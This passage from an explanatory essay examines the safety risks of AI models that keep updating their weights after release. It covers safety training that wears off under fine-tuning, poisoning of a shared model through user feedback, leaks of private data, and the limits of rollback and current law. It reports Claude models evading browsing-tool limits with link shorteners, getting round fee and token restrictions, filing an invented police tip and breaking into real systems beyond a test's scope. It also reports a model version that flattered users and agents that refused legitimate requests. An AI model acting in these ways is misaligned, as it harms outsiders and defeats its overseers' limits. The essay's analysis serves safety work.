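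A developer whose model learns by keeping notes has to test it with a full memory as well as an empty one. But notes are much easier to correct than weights. Oxford AIGI observes that a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights.

### Safety training that wears off

An update can damage a model's safety training as well as its older abilities. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a reinforcement learning method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model was less safe after this training. When they tested two 7-billion-parameter models every ten steps over 200 training steps, the share of safe responses to harmful requests tended to fall throughout. A computer-use agent that learned by practising on its own failures began to carry out harmful instructions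 it had previously refused, and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

Reinforcement learning usually preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, but these results suggest that it can still weaken safety behaviour. However, several of the Absolute-Zero models started from base versions without the safety training of a released assistant, and an assistant might retain more of its safety behaviour.

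Supervised fine-tuning on harmless data can have the same effect. *Unforgotten Safety* reports that attacks on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B succeeded more often after training on school mathematics, film-review classification, or code. Adding harmful examples weakened the models' safety further. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough to weaken the patterns of internal activity that lead a model to refuse.

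Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning weakens a model's safety behavior. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the problem as a kind of catastrophic forgetting and tests methods designed to prevent it. *RefusalGuard* finds that forgetting alone does not explain it well, because the updates actively change the parts of the network involved in refusing. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise describes the problem as a structural property of fine-tuning. If that is right, developers will need to restrict which parts of the network an update can change, as well as remove bad examples from the training data.

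*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 800 steps and found that they became less safe even when all their experience was harmless. Adding examples of refusals to the training experience made them safer, but also made them refuse too many legitimate requests.

A developer that compares each version of a model only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline in safety. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points, and the developer tests each version on 1,000 such requests. The standard error of the difference between two versions is about 0.44 points, so no single update would look harmful. After 33 updates, about a week at Composer's pace, the refusal rate would be 95.7%, and the model would comply with dangerous requests more than four times as often as the original release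 did. Comparing every version with the original release would reveal the change.

Oxford AIGI suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with a new evaluation if it drifts too far. The distance would have to be measured on dangerous requests specifically, because a change that affects one request in 100,000 would barely change an average over ordinary use. The essay also proposes checking after each update whether the mechanisms behind refusal are still intact, since these might deteriorate before the model's behaviour does. The measurements in *RefusalGuard* are an early step, but researchers don't yet have mature tools for tracking such mechanisms as a model learns.

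### Users who teach bad lessons

Some users will try to change a shared model on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one person's feedback can affect a model even when it is mixed with everyone else's. They simulated a malicious user who could only write prompts and rate the answers, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of malicious and ordinary feedback.

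In one experiment, researchers tried to make the model believe false financial news. The model chose the false statement in 34% of multiple-choice tests with no malicious feedback, and in 73% after training on 100 malicious items mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Success depended much more on the number of malicious items than on their share of the data. The researchers suggest that malicious items all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and does little to cancel their effect. If this holds for larger systems, having more honest users would provide little protection.

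False beliefs were much harder to instil when the model answered in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 feedback items were malicious, only 16% of its answers repeated the falsehood. Insecure code was a more serious problem, because with 200 malicious items out of 2,000, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. The model could already write insecure code, so the feedback only had to make it more likely to do so.

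The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed in these experiments, so a developer who checked only for lost abilities would have noticed nothing wrong. Hillel and colleagues used open models and could not test the private safeguards of commercial ones. A company can look for groups of accounts that give similar feedback, or limit how much any one account affects an update. Cursor's reward depends partly on whether people keep the code, which is harder to fake than a rating.

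### Private data and the terms of use

Updates to shared weights can carry information from one customer to another. If a law firm's agent learns the terms of a confidential settlement and the developer trains the shared model on that session, another firm's agent might later reproduce those terms. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data, including some that had appeared in only one document.

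Developers can remove obvious secrets before training, as Tencent does with passwords in Echo. Sentences that are confidential only because of who wrote them are harder to recognise. If a customer asks for their data to be deleted six months later, a model that updates hourly will have gone through more than 4,000 versions since it was trained on that data. The developer would have to retrain from a version that predates the customer's session, or find some way to remove the data's influence from the current model.

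Terms of use limit this risk mainly by excluding businesses' data from training. Under terms introduced in 2025, Anthropic trains on consumers' chats and coding sessions if their settings allow it, but its commercial terms exclude customers' data by default. That year, OpenAI trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out, but by default did not train on data from its business products. These defaults keep the work that Patel thinks models most need to learn from out of training.

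Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. In the recorded version of the essay, Patel says deals for new users of coding products already work this way. A business would have to weigh a better or cheaper model against its clients' confidentiality, and the clients might never hear about the choice.

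### Many copies of one model

Giving each customer a separate set of weights would keep their data apart, but evaluators would no longer have a single model to test. If one copy in 1,000 has learned something dangerous, an evaluator who tests 100 copies at random has about a 90% chance of missing all the dangerous ones.

Patel welcomes the variety. Fewer than five prominent models now serve most users, and they are much alike because they trained on similar data. With more varied models, a flaw in one would be less likely to affect everyone. But a criminal could also train a private copy to stop refusing, and no other user would be able to notice. This might not take long, given how few harmful examples were needed in *RefusalGuard*.

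### Which safeguards survive faster updates?

Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed models also carry risks, whether they are left to deteriorate or retrained by people. A frozen coding assistant, for example, may keep recommending a software library after someone has found a security hole in it. Attackers also keep finding new ways around a model's refusals. But a developer could respond by training a new version privately and testing it before release, and the same objection applies to their wider case for continual learning.

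Testing each new version works well when updates are months apart, but only automatic tests, like those Cursor runs before it releases a version of Composer, can keep up with updates that are hours apart. If outside experts took two weeks to evaluate a model that updated every hour, their report would describe a version 336 updates old. Their findings could still be useful if quick tests showed that the model had changed little since that version.

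Patel proposes that governments replace checks before release with monthly or quarterly inspections. A model updated hourly would change more than 2,000 times between quarterly inspections, so inspectors would need to examine the process that produces the updates. They could ask which sessions the developer uses for training, what would block an update, and whether anyone has tried to poison the data. Oxford AIGI suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model has learned, which would make such inspections possible. Patel also says he isn't aware of much research on keeping a model safe through constant updates. There is now some, but much of it uses models with about 7 billion parameters.

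Developers can also keep old versions and return to one when an update goes wrong. Behdin and colleagues recommend having a fallback policy ready and monitoring the system continuously. Returning to an old version still works with hourly updates if the fault shows quickly. OpenAI took four days to begin withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. With hourly updates, going back four days would discard 96 updates, including any good ones. If someone had poisoned the model slowly over several months, the developer might not know which version was safe. Restoring old weights also can't undo what the faulty version has already done, such as sending an email.

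Giving each customer a separate copy of the model makes testing harder but repairs easier. If what a copy learns from one customer is stored in a LoRA adapter, the developer can delete that adapter without affecting anyone else, which also fulfils a request to delete private data. To stop customers from training a copy to stop refusing harmful requests, a developer could put a separate filter with fixed weights between the model and the user. The developer could test that filter once for all the copies. It would catch only the kinds of harm it was trained to recognise, and the developer would need to update it as attackers adapted.

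### What Claude did on real websites

An agent that learns in the real world has to try things there, and some of its mistakes will affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic has run into this problem even in testing, and its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool.

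The server belonged to a university and one of the databases to a state agency, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. The form was a police department's tip page. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used it to claim that it had seen someone matching a description in a homicide case. An invented tip of this kind could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

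Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, and that it briefed the White House and told each government agency involved. Rijo notes that the report does not give the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they happened. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Switching off access protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use.

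Other incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The UK AI Security Institute ran a separate test with internet access deliberately left on, and Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these actions affected real people and organisations. In both sets of tests, the models had been asked to hack and ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so the rate of 9 in 43 is weak evidence of how they would behave in ordinary office work.

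These incidents show that a model can do harm in the real world before anyone has corrected it, whereas an invented police tip in a sandbox is only a failed rollout. They don't show that changing weights are dangerous, because nothing in the accounts suggests that the models were learning as they acted.

A fault can also go unnoticed for months. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as severe. A model that updated every five hours would have gone through about 1,000 versions between January and August. If its reward had favoured finishing the task, those updates could have reinforced the behaviour that led to the break-in before anyone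 noticed it.

### What the law requires after a change

Oxford AIGI argues that current rules assume a clear line between developing a model and deploying it. That is broadly true of California's SB 53, though the law covers some later changes. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and must explain in its safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. If the developer judges each update separately, many small updates could add up to a very different model without a new report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

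The European Union's AI Act deals with the question more directly, as its rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, mention systems that continue to learn after release. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the provider planned in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as substantial. This resembles Oxford AIGI's limit on drift, provided that the plan sets clear boundaries. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires providers to keep assessing and reducing serious risks. A voluntary code of practice adds that they should generally update their safety reports at least every six months. None of these laws specifies how to test a model whose weights change every day.

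Patel concludes that locking in a system of safety regulation now would be unwise, because nobody knows what the technology will look like even in a year. But some rules don't depend on when training ends. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours, whichever version of the model was involved. Those deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident, so they would not have shortened the months that passed before Anthropic found the January break-in.
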